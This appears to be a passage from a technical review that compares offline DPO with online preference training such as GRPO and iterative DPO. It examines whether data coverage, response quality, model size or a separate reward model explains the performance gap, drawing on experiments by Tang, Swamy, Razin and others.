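A much larger comparison at Google tested whether different losses perform alike, though not on math. Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, ran 17 algorithms on Reddit summaries and helpful or harmless dialogue, using Gemma models with 2 billion parameters. They tried three values for each of three settings per algorithm, for a total of more than 3,500 runs. A 7B Gemma model then compared the best versions with the SFT model on 200 prompts:

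| Algorithm | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75% | 68% |
| DPO | 69% | 69% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69% | 69% |
| IPO | 69% | 51% |
| Training on the best of several samples | 68% | 58% |
| PPO | 58% | 59% |
| KTO | 57% | 59% |

Spangher and colleagues ranked DPO in the top group with GRPO and REINFORCE, ahead of PPO. But their version of DPO collects new preferences during training, so the results don't show how well offline DPO performs. They do support the claim that online DPO can perform about as well as GRPO, which Lanchantin and colleagues also found on chat tasks with a larger model.

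The order within the top group is uncertain because each win rate, measured on 200 prompts, has a margin of error of about six points. The judge was also right only about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, even a model that was better on every prompt would win only about 70% of comparisons, so its errors could hide real differences among the top models. IPO's fall from 69% to 51% between the tasks suggests that a small change in the loss can still matter in some settings.

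### Other comparisons on math

Few recent studies give DPO and an online method the same math problems and the same checker. One that comes close is a February 2025 project by Zhang, Yao and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with repeated rounds of DPO and a rule-based answer checker. The *Online-DPO-R1* model card describes the result as comparable to PPO from the same base model, and RLHFlow's code release of the same name lists 76.8% on MATH500 for iterative DPO. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with 16 responses took the same base model to between 75.9% and 77.4%, depending on the training problems. The two teams may have tested their models differently, so these scores are only roughly comparable.

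*Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou, 2025) compared offline DPO with GRPO on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. On GSM8K, DPO led by 6.5 points at 1.5B and 11 points at 3B, but GRPO led by 28.5 points at 7B and 1.5 points at 14B. The test had 200 questions, so the gap at 14B is three answers.

Answer format probably partly explains this pattern too. The GRPO models were briefly trained on the required format and then rewarded for using it, while the DPO models learned from about 1,200 stored pairs. The 7B DPO model scored 43.5%, whereas the untrained 7B model in Li's study scored 75.8% on the same benchmark. Both methods also did far worse at 3B than at 1.5B, as in Li's strict scores. Mohammadi and colleagues suspect unsuitable training settings, but Li's flexible scores suggest that formatting may also be a cause.

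*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that iterative DPO on Qwen3-0.6B averaged 40.6% over five math benchmarks, while GRPO reached at most 34.8%. However, GRPO trained for only one round and on different questions, so the gap can't show that DPO has the better loss.

Rao and colleagues also found a problem with automatic checkers that affects both methods. They had people reread responses that the checker had accepted as correct. People judged 28% of these responses wrong for problems where two attempts were enough to produce one accepted and one rejected response, and 49% wrong for problems that took five to eight attempts. Sampling more responses to find a correct one can therefore add faulty examples. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, iterative DPO averaged 21.7% with two samples per problem and 20.7% with 16.

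| Study | Model and test | DPO | Online RL | Main difference in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Math500 | Offline 53.7%, online 58.7% | GRPO 58.1% | Offline DPO kept its reference model fixed |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | Offline 34.0% | SGRPO 32.5% | Online run used far more compute |
| Li | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | Offline 49.1% | SGRPO 58.0% | Online run used more compute |
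| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | Iterative 76.8% | PPO comparable, by the team's account | PPO samples continuously, DPO in rounds |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B, GSM8K | Offline 43.5% | GRPO 72.0% | Different data, format rewards only for GRPO |
| Mohammadi and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B, GSM8K | Offline 74.0% | GRPO 75.5% | Same as at 7B |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, five tests | Iterative 40.6% | GRPO 34.8% | Different questions, one round for GRPO |

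Scores in different rows aren't comparable, even when the model and test have the same names. Before any further training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% on Math500 in the experiments of Lanchantin and colleagues but 29.0% in those of Rao and colleagues. That 18-point difference is larger than the gap between offline DPO and online training in every row except Mohammadi and colleagues' 7B result.

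## Do data coverage, data quality or model size explain the gap?

Offline training fell behind online training in most of the chat and math experiments, including those where the starting model wrote all the offline responses. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (May 2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested five possible explanations: the offline data covers too few kinds of response, its responses are too poor, the policy judges responses less accurately than a separate preference model does, the loss function is at fault, or the policy is too small.

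### A comparison at equal KL divergence

The researchers needed a measure of true quality that they could apply thousands of times. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on human comparisons and treated its outputs as the truth. Given a prompt and two responses, the model estimates the probability that the first response is better. They used it to relabel the pairs in four datasets: Reddit summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena conversations.

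Offline training used the relabeled pairs directly. Online training first used the pairs to train a smaller "proxy" preference model, which then labeled the policy's new responses. The online policy therefore received no new judgments from the golden model.

The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters and came from T5, an older family of Google language models. Supervised fine-tuning used both responses from every pair, so the starting model would write responses similar to the stored ones.

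Both methods used the IPO loss. If $\Delta$ is the log-ratio of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, IPO minimizes

$$\left(\beta\,\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is zero when $\Delta = 5$, meaning training has raised the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one about 150-fold. The loss rises again if $\Delta$ increases further, whereas the DPO loss would keep falling. Tang and colleagues left out PPO because it is designed for samples from the current policy and has no obvious offline version. Its value network would have added another difference between the methods.

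Each policy competed against a fixed opponent on 2,048 prompts, with the golden model as judge. The researchers plotted win rates against KL divergence from the SFT model for many checkpoints. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence prevents a method from looking better only because it trained for longer or with a weaker penalty. With both methods, the win rate rose and then fell as over-optimization set in. On all four datasets, online training had a higher peak win rate and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference between the peaks was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two datasets.

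Unequal tuning probably doesn't explain this result. The online runs used one fixed set of hyperparameters, while the offline results pooled runs with three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two training lengths. Offline training therefore had more chances to do well, although the online settings came partly from extensive earlier tuning on the summaries.

The comparison did not match compute. At 32 pairs per update, an online run of 4,000 updates generated 256,000 responses and also needed the proxy model. KL divergence, which the paper calls a budget, doesn't measure the compute used in training.

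The simulated judge is a bigger limitation. A T5 proxy may learn the preferences of a larger T5 model more easily than those of people, and online training depends on the proxy being right about new responses. *CroCo* reports the opposite ranking with an external reward model. Offline DPO rose about 0.6 above its baseline score and stayed there, while online DPO never moved more than 0.2 from it. The paper attributes this to the online policy exploiting the reward model's biases. Tang and colleagues also drew their test prompts from the training data, so their win rates don't measure how well either method generalizes to new prompts.

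### Coverage

An online run trains on responses from a long series of slightly different policies. If its advantage comes only from this variety, a stored dataset with the same variety should work equally well.

To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all the pairs from an online run, with the proxy's labels, and used them to train a fresh copy of the SFT model offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the same model receives the same data and therefore the same updates. But losing just one or two batches made the learning curves diverge drastically.

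They then shuffled the saved pairs. The new policy trained on the same prompts, responses and labels, but a pair written by the final policy might now come first. This did little better than ordinary offline training. Performance fell only when they shuffled more than a small amount, which fits the semi-online experiments, where slightly old responses worked about as well as new ones.

Chatbot Arena was the exception. Training on shuffled data from the online run came much closer to online performance there, but this is not a practical shortcut because a developer would have to complete an online run to get the data.

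The experiment shows that variety alone doesn't explain the gap with this loss. It doesn't refute Song and colleagues' theorem that offline methods need coverage of every response any policy might generate, because one saved run covers only the responses its own policies generated.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* treats coverage as something that changes during training, so the order of the data matters. Each update brings the policy closer to the best policy, so its next responses cover the best policy's responses better, and the next update has a smaller error. If coverage were all that mattered, responses from the end of an online run should make excellent training data.

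### Response quality

Shuffling also moves some of the poor responses from early in the run to the end of training, where they might undo earlier progress. If poor responses are the problem, training on pairs generated by a strong policy should fix it.

Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses to every prompt and the golden model to label the pairs. They then trained the SFT model offline on these pairs for 20,000 updates, with several learning rates. The policy improved slightly, but its win rate stayed low, far below the online policy's, even though its training used fresh golden labels and the online policy's training never had.

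They also tried pairs from different stages of the online run:

| Who wrote the two responses | Similar to the starting model's output | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and online policy after 800 updates | One | Similar to the original; the better of the two depends on the dataset |
| Online policy after 800 and after 4,000 updates | Neither | Worse |
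| Online policy after 4,000 updates, twice | Neither | Little better than the SFT model |

Including at least one response from the SFT model helped most. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help when both were far from what the starting model would write.

A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, by Pan, Cai and colleagues, helps explain the last row. Let $p^{+}$ be the distribution of chosen responses and $p^{-}$ that of rejected ones. If the two are independent, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is proportional to

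$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{p^{+}(y \mid x)}{p^{-}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Features that are equally common in the chosen and rejected responses cancel in the formula. If the final policy always writes well-organized answers and the SFT model doesn't, pairs from the final policy contain no evidence that organization is good, because every rejected response is well organized too. The formula doesn't explain the third row, where the later policy presumably wrote most of the chosen responses. A more likely cause there is that the responses are too far from what the SFT model usually writes. If it would almost never write either response in a pair, changing their relative probability may hardly affect what it does write.

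Data quality mattered more in newer experiments. Pan and colleagues started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, which scored 12.7 on length-controlled AlpacaEval, and used a 27B reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, improving the chosen response raised the score from 25.8 to 36.5. When the chosen response was always the best, changing the rejected response from the worst to the second-best lowered the score only to 33.6.

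Much of this gain may come from imitating better text, since ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8. Imitation was much harder with Tang and colleagues' pairs from the final policy, because the chosen and rejected responses were equally polished.

On-policy data can also help more when the chosen responses are good. Pan and colleagues made 10% of the data on-policy by adding rejected responses from the model being trained. The score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with poor ones.

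Which of the two matters more depends on the starting model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, compared stored UltraFeedback pairs with pairs from the model being trained, using the same preference model to label both. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval scores after one round of DPO:

| Training pairs | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B SFT | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
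| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Stored responses | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| The model's own responses | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from stored ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own responses as from stored ones. But after a first round on stored pairs, Zephyr also did better with its own responses, scoring 33.3 after a second round on them, compared with 23.8 after a second round on stored pairs. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model needs diverse data first and high-quality data later. Another possible explanation is that a weak model rarely writes responses worth learning from.

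Higher-quality chosen responses don't always help. *InCo-DPO* (2025) describes a test in which every chosen response came from a stronger model and every rejected one came from the model being trained. The researchers dropped any pair where the stronger model's response had the lower reward. This still worked less well than training only on the model's own responses. They suspect that the rule distorted the preferences, because it excluded every case where the model's own response was better.

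Closeness also mattered in *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026), where smaller models learned from responses saved during a larger model's reinforcement learning. On math, with both SFT and DPO, training on the responses to which the larger model gave the highest probability worked better on average than training on random ones. The researchers attribute this to those responses also being likely under the smaller model. High absolute quality is therefore not always enough, and *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) presents evidence that it is not always necessary, because pairs can improve a model even when the chosen response is no better than what the model already writes, as long as the rejected one is worse in an informative way.

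### Classifying pairs and writing responses

Offline DPO and IPO train the policy as a classifier. It classifies a pair correctly if the chosen response has the higher log-ratio. A separate preference model might classify pairs more accurately and so give online training better guidance. If so, improving the offline policy's classification accuracy should also improve its responses.

The experiments supported the first part of this explanation. Tang and colleagues' proxy models reached 70–90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. The proxies were also more accurate on responses from the online run, though less so as the policy moved away from the original data. The proxies had an advantage because they processed both responses together, while a policy scores each separately.

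The second part did not hold. Among the offline checkpoints, accuracy had little relation to win rate. The online policies wrote better responses but classified slightly less than 50% of the stored pairs correctly, about the same as guessing. These results rule out a simple link between a policy's classification accuracy and the quality of its responses, but they don't show whether a more accurate proxy makes online training work better.

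A policy can classify two stored responses correctly without being likely to write either. Both online and offline training made the stored chosen responses less likely, and offline training did so more. Lambert describes the same drop in DPO runs.

Online training uses the same loss but keeps changing the pairs. Once the policy has learned to prefer one of its likely responses to another, it generates different responses, which become the next pairs. The policy doesn't train on any fixed dataset long enough to classify it well, but it keeps moving probability toward better text. Even the online policies couldn't classify their own responses significantly better than chance. A policy that fully optimized the loss should be able to, so none of them was close to the theoretical optimum.

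Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observed a similar split within a single DPO run. They trained Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF and counted a pair as correctly ranked if the policy gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, regardless of the reference model's probabilities. At first, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the policy moved further from the reference model, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on held-out pairs was still improving at that point, so monitoring the loss alone would not have revealed the decline.

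The loss can also fall without changing how the policy ranks many pairs. If the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability $c$ higher than the chosen one, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once its DPO loss is at most

$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

Long responses can easily have a difference of $c = 50$. At that value and $\beta = 0.1$, the loss must fall from 0.69 to below 0.007. In Chen and colleagues' run, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly by the time the held-out loss reached its minimum. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives simple examples in which the policy with the lower DPO loss has the lower win rate.

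Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case of the split in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes through a network, where a correct route visits every point once and returns to the start. The trained model's log-ratio was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, but the model couldn't generate any correct routes.

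### Imitation instead of contrast

Tang and colleagues also tried a loss called Best-of-2. Like RAFT, it trains the model to imitate the better response and ignores the other, so it doesn't contrast the two.

Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did about as well and sometimes slightly better. So the contrast between responses can't be the only cause of the gap. But with Best-of-2, shuffled data from the online run worked about as well as online training itself, over the range of KL divergence the runs reached. Coverage therefore explains much of the gap for this loss. Imitating a good response is useful at any point in training, but comparing two responses may help only when the policy is likely to write them.

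In November 2026, Sheng, Gu and colleagues reported further evidence for this difference from a newer model in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved the responses from 1,000 steps of online training on math with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using MaxRL, a relative of GRPO that gives more weight to hard problems. They first trained a fresh copy of the base model on the saved batches in the original order, with the original loss and rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose briefly, then fell to nearly zero by step 100.

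Their explanation is that the loss makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. While the copy is identical to the policy that wrote the batch, the push away from average responses cancels out. Once small numerical errors make the two differ, the loss tends to push them further apart. Tang and colleagues' replay was more stable, which they attribute partly to IPO's penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

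Sheng and colleagues then replaced the loss with plain imitation of all the saved responses, correct and incorrect, with one update per batch. The results depended on the order:

- In the original order, the copy followed the online run closely. Its average distance from the online scores was between 0.2 and 1.1 points on four benchmarks.
- In shuffled order, it improved but leveled off below the online run.
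- In reverse order, MATH-500 accuracy rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, close to the final online score, then fell back to about 57% as the copy reached the early batches.

A model trained to imitate every response ends up resembling the ones it saw last. This may explain why shuffling the data hurt performance here but not with Best-of-2, which trains the model to imitate only the better responses.

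Repeatedly training the copy to imitate the responses in the final batch alone, 0.1% of the total, brought it within one point of the online model on each of three benchmarks. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed the last 50 batches to get that close on grade-school math.

Tang and colleagues found that pairs from the final online policy were almost useless for offline IPO. The models and tasks differ, but together the results suggest that good responses are enough when the loss trains the model to imitate them, but that a loss which also makes some responses less likely works only if the responses come from a policy close to the current one. Both cases still required online training to produce the good responses.

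### Policy size

A larger policy might generalize well enough from stored pairs to make online training unnecessary. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter proxy. They scored each method by dividing the 90th percentile of its results by the corresponding online figure for the same policy size.

Ordinary offline training caught up with online training only slowly as the policy model got larger. Offline training on the shuffled online data caught up much faster on two of the three tasks, but the trend on Chatbot Arena was unclear. The order of the data may therefore matter less for larger models, so coverage may explain more of the remaining gap.

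Tang and colleagues changed more than model size. To save compute, they cut the batch size from 32 to 16 for the 3B policy and 8 for the 11B policy, and trained for fewer steps. The small proxy may also have limited the larger online policies. Tang and colleagues expect a larger proxy to raise online performance and widen the gap again.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) includes a smaller test that used DPO to train Llama 3 models on either a stored dataset or one round of their own responses. At 3B, training on the model's own responses always gave the higher win rate. At 8B, it only matched the best checkpoints from training on stored data. Comparing against the best checkpoints favors offline training, because its win rate peaked and then fell, while the runs on the model's own responses were more stable. Two model sizes are also too few to establish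 a trend, and Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gap on chat tasks with another 8B model.

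## Does the separate reward model explain the gap?

Unlike offline DPO, online training usually uses a separate reward model as well as new responses. Tang and colleagues found that their separate preference model classified pairs more accurately than their offline policies did, but concluded that the main benefit came from sampling. Swamy and colleagues argue instead that the benefit comes from the reward model, because it is easier to learn from preference pairs than a good policy is.

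### Why a reward model might be easier to learn

Their explanation, the generation-verification hypothesis, applies to tasks where judging a response is simpler than writing a good one. In a maze, for example, a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction to produce a route, but checking the route only requires seeing whether it reaches the goal without passing through a wall.

Large networks often need fewer examples to learn a simple function than a complicated one. A reward model trained on a limited number of pairs may therefore find a simple scoring rule, and reinforcement learning then finds the best policy for that rule. Offline DPO searches a much larger set of policies, including some that are optimal only for complicated rewards. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the two-stage procedure gives the same policy as fitting the pairs directly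 while allowing only policies that are optimal for simple rewards. They know of no practical way to impose that restriction other than training a reward model first.

DPO's log-ratios also define a reward function, so it isn't obvious why DPO can't learn the same simple rule. The difficulty, as in Shi and colleagues' two-token task, is that a policy's score for an opening $u$ has to reflect every response that could follow. Leaving out the reference model and setting $\beta = 1$, that score is

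$$Q(u) = \log \sum_{y \text{ starting with } u} e^{r(x,y)}$$

Suppose there are only four possible two-word summaries. Two start with the same word and have rewards of 2 and 0. The other two start with a different word and both have a reward of 1. The average reward is 1 for either opening, but the optimal policy chooses the first opening 61% of the time, because $e^2 + e^0$ is larger than $e^1 + e^1$. A reward model only has to score the four finished summaries, while the policy's choice of first word depends on a sum over every possible continuation. With real summaries, that sum covers an enormous number of continuations.

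### The summarization experiments

Swamy and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Reddit summaries, using Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same pairs. The reward model differed only in having a layer that outputs a score instead of token probabilities.

After tuning offline DPO extensively, the researchers used the DPO loss with the same settings for both the offline and online runs. For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, and the researchers paired the summaries that the reward model scored highest and lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than offline DPO's, a difference well beyond sampling error for 600 test posts.

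"Online" is used unusually here, because the policy wrote all its summaries in one batch before training. This makes the method a single round of iterative DPO. When the SFT model wrote the batch, the setup was close to what Lanchantin and colleagues call offline training. The responses weren't refreshed during training, so refreshing can't explain the gap. The gap could come from the reward model, from using the model's own summaries instead of text written by people and other models, or from the contrast between the best and worst of 25 summaries.

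The researchers also tested several other explanations:

| Proposed explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training takes more steps | Give offline DPO a second pass over its data | An online round with the same number of steps did better |
| Online training exploits GPT-4o's biases | Measure fit to the preference data and KL divergence instead | Online training still did better |
| Offline DPO controls KL divergence poorly | Use the same DPO penalty in both runs | The gap remained |
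| Extra examples make optimization easier | Nearly triple the online data by adding prompts | Almost no improvement |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | Use only pairs written by the SFT model | One round from the SFT model matched offline DPO; a round from the DPO policy improved on it |

The third test is weaker than it looks because equal penalties don't ensure equal KL divergence. In the fourth, adding prompts didn't help, but the test didn't examine whether responses from a newer policy would help.

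The last test also gives some support to the view that sampling matters. GPT-4o labeled the SFT model's summaries for offline DPO, while a reward model trained on those labels ranked a new batch from the same SFT model for online DPO. Online DPO lost its usual advantage and regained it only when the summaries came from the improved DPO policy. This suggests that much of the original gap came from which model wrote the training summaries. It doesn't prove that the reward model was useless, because offline DPO used labels directly from the eventual judge.

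Swamy and colleagues reject the idea that fresh samples have value in themselves. Their main reason is the data processing inequality, which implies that sampling adds no new information about preferences. But the inequality applies to the reward model too. If a reward model can help by making existing information easier to use, fresh samples might help in the same way.

The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with enough preference data, because the pairs would then determine the right policy directly. Instead, the gap stayed roughly constant as the researchers trained on a larger share of the 92,900 pairs. They infer that summarization would need far more pairs to close the gap. They may be right, but the prediction remains unsupported.

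### Making judging as hard as writing

If the hypothesis is right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is no easier than writing. Swamy and colleagues built two tasks of this kind.

The first experiment used two-word summaries and cut the token limit from 53 to 5. Writing a summary this short is almost as easy as judging one, because the policy has little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs. After offline DPO, a round of online DPO raised the win rate by only about one point.

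The second task made judging harder by replacing GPT-4o's judgments with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order in the new summary. A reward model that doesn't see the reference would have to memorize it to predict this score, and a model that had memorized the reference could copy it. An online round gave no improvement over offline DPO, but a second pass of offline DPO did slightly better, so the policy had not reached the highest possible score.

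Both results match the prediction, but other explanations predict them too. When responses are at most five tokens long, the stored pairs cover a much larger share of the possible responses, so coverage-based theories also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L experiment, the reward model cannot reliably score summaries of a new post, and online training with an unreliable reward model should fail regardless of why it usually works.

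The researchers also cite best-of-$N$ sampling as evidence that summaries are easy to judge. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as those the same size as the policy, and larger ones brought no clear benefit. This is what we would expect if a simple rule is enough to score summaries, but limits in the preference data could also explain it. The result may not apply to general assistants, since Ivison and colleagues found that a larger reward model greatly improved best-of-16 results.

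### How well DPO's implicit reward generalizes

A separate reward model could still help if this hypothesis is wrong, because it might score new responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio. Rafailov and colleagues left open how well DPO generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward function, though their first results suggested that it generalized about as well as PPO.

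Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared DPO's implicit reward with a separate reward model. They trained Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset at a time, then tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the separate reward model was more accurate in 52% of the experiments, which is about even. On the other datasets it was more accurate more than 90% of the time, though its average lead was only about 3 percentage points and its largest was 7.

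The implicit reward sometimes scored higher than the separate reward model. With training data from Chatbot Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward scored 60.1% on RewardBench and the separate reward model scored 56.3%. With UltraFeedback data, the implicit reward scored 63.8% and the reward model 69.4%.

A later test found a larger difference and a possible cause. Razin and colleagues, whose Pythia model recognized correct routes but couldn't write any, trained both kinds of reward on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows how often each preferred the better response:

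| Training data | Test data | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Math and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | New pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Math pairs from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

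Razin and colleagues argue that the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. A reward model scores the network's internal representation of a whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. The implicit reward instead adds up log-ratios for individual tokens. Because the probabilities of all possible tokens at a position must add up to 1, raising the probability of "yes" at the start of an answer can lower the probability of "sure", even though the two words mean nearly the same thing there.

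They demonstrated this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses all agreed and the rejected ones all disagreed. Both kinds of reward reached 100% accuracy on the original wording. On paraphrases, the separate reward model stayed at 100%, but the implicit reward fell to about 2%, which means training had led it to score the rejected response higher in nearly every case.

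This gives another explanation for the lower accuracy of DPO's implicit reward in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. Razin and colleagues also prove that learning to judge does not require learning to write. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, a policy need not increase the total probability of correct responses by more than a factor of

$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

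With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 148. If the reference model has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing a correct response, the trained policy can judge perfectly and still almost never write one. So the difficulty of writing correct responses doesn't explain why the implicit reward judges less accurately, although it may explain why the final DPO policy writes worse responses.

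The two studies disagree about unfamiliar subjects. In Razin and colleagues' tests, the implicit reward trained on UltraFeedback was about 10 points more accurate than the reward model on math and code. Lin and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma-2B. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reward model scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%. Performance on new wordings is probably more relevant to online training than performance on unfamiliar subjects, because the policy mostly writes new answers to familiar kinds of prompts.

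### Distilling the reward model into an offline policy

If a reward model makes better use of the stored pairs, an offline method might benefit from it without generating any text. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. It has three steps:

1. Train a reward model on the stored pairs.
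2. Use it to estimate the probability $\hat p$ that the chosen response in each stored pair is really better.
3. Train the policy to match that probability, or a mixture of it and the recorded label.

If $m$ is the margin in the DPO loss, DP3O minimizes

$$-t \log \sigma(m) - (1-t)\log \sigma(-m), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

At $\alpha = 1$, this is ordinary DPO. Suppose $\alpha = 0$ and the reward model gives the chosen response a 70% chance of being better. The loss is then lowest at a margin of about 0.85 and, unlike the DPO loss, rises if the margin grows further. If the reward model gives the chosen response only a 30% chance, the loss is lowest at about −0.85, so training favors the response that the label rejected. An $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps some of the original label's influence.

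The reward model can estimate how clear each win was from patterns across many pairs, and DP3O passes this estimate to the policy.

Zhang and colleagues tested DP3O on HH-RLHF dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. A larger model based on Mistral-7B provided the true preferences. It relabeled the stored pairs and judged the results. The reward model for DP3O and iterative DPO started from the same SFT model as the policy. Iterative DPO ran for three rounds, each on a different third of the prompts, and sampled eight responses to each prompt.

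Offline DPO won 63.3% of the time, DP3O 68.0% and iterative DPO 72.7%, averaged over comparisons with the SFT model's responses and the dataset's chosen responses. DP3O closed half the gap between offline and iterative DPO. It took 1.55 hours, 42% less than iterative DPO's 2.67 hours but more than offline DPO's 0.92. An earlier method from Fisch and colleagues, which trains the policy to match the reward model's scores instead of its probabilities, won 64.6% of the time.

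Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, which overstates its dialogue results. In a larger test with Mistral-7B, they report that DP3O performed similarly to iterative DPO in about half the time. DP3O also scored higher than DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval, with 17.6% against 15.1% for Mistral-7B and 19.3% against 18.2% for Llama-3-8B. The DPO scores came from another team's paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gains over DPO.

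DP3O needs a reasonably accurate reward model, but it depends on that accuracy less than iterative DPO does. When the researchers flipped 30% of the preference labels, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons, iterative DPO 54.4% and offline DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, DP3O fell to 39.9%, while iterative DPO got worse after each round and fell to 11.3%. Iterative DPO turned the reward model's uncertain predictions into definite winners and losers, then trained the next policy on them.

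#### Fitting random labels

In another test, Zhang and colleagues replaced the training labels with random ones, leaving no preferences to learn. Over three passes through the data, Pythia-1.4B trained with DPO memorized the labels almost perfectly, while a reward model based on the same network stayed near chance. They conclude that DPO's implicit reward can express more functions and is therefore more prone to overfitting.

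If so, the equivalence theorem's assumption of equally flexible rewards fails even when both models share a network. But the experiment mainly shows which model fits random labels more easily under these training settings. Training the reward model also updated all of the network's weights, and the model might have memorized the labels with longer training or a higher learning rate.

### Reward model or fresh responses?

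The most useful evidence comes from experiments that keep the sampling procedure the same and change only the source of the labels. In Lin and colleagues' experiment with Gemma-2B, offline DPO scored 10.1% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. Two further rounds of training on the policy's own responses raised the score to 11.1% when the pairs were chosen using DPO's implicit reward, and to 13.9% when they were chosen using a separate reward model.

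Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on dialogue. With their DP3O results, it gives nearly every combination of responses and labels:

| Source of preferences | Stored responses | New responses over three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels or DPO's implicit reward | 63.3% | 66.8% |
| Reward model, winner and loser only | – | 72.7% |
| Reward model, probabilities | 68.0% | 74.3% |

In the first row, offline DPO used the original labels, while the iterative version used its own implicit reward to label new responses. New responses added 3.5 points in that row and 6.3 points in the last row, where both runs used the reward model's probabilities. The reward model added 4.7 points with stored responses and at least 5.9 with new ones. New responses and the reward model therefore contributed broadly similar amounts. The exact shares are uncertain because the comparison uses one small model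 and a simulated judge, and the paper does not report variation between training runs.

These results conflict with the claim that fresh sampling explains the whole gap, but not with the view that it helps. The reward model can't be the whole explanation either. On three of Tang and colleagues' four datasets, shuffling the data from an online run removed most of the run's advantage, even though every pair kept its label from the separate preference model. Lanchantin and colleagues used the same reward model in every chat run and still found a large advantage for fresher responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* also reports that methods that distill a reward into the policy work better with on-policy data than with off-policy data.

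An experiment to separate the two causes would use a fixed set of human preference pairs as its only source of judgments and train one reward model on them. It would then combine each of three sources of responses (the stored dataset, a frozen copy of the SFT model and a regularly refreshed copy of the policy) with each of two sources of labels (the reward model and DPO's implicit reward). Every combination would use the same number of pairs and updates and the same label format, either probabilities or simple winners and losers.

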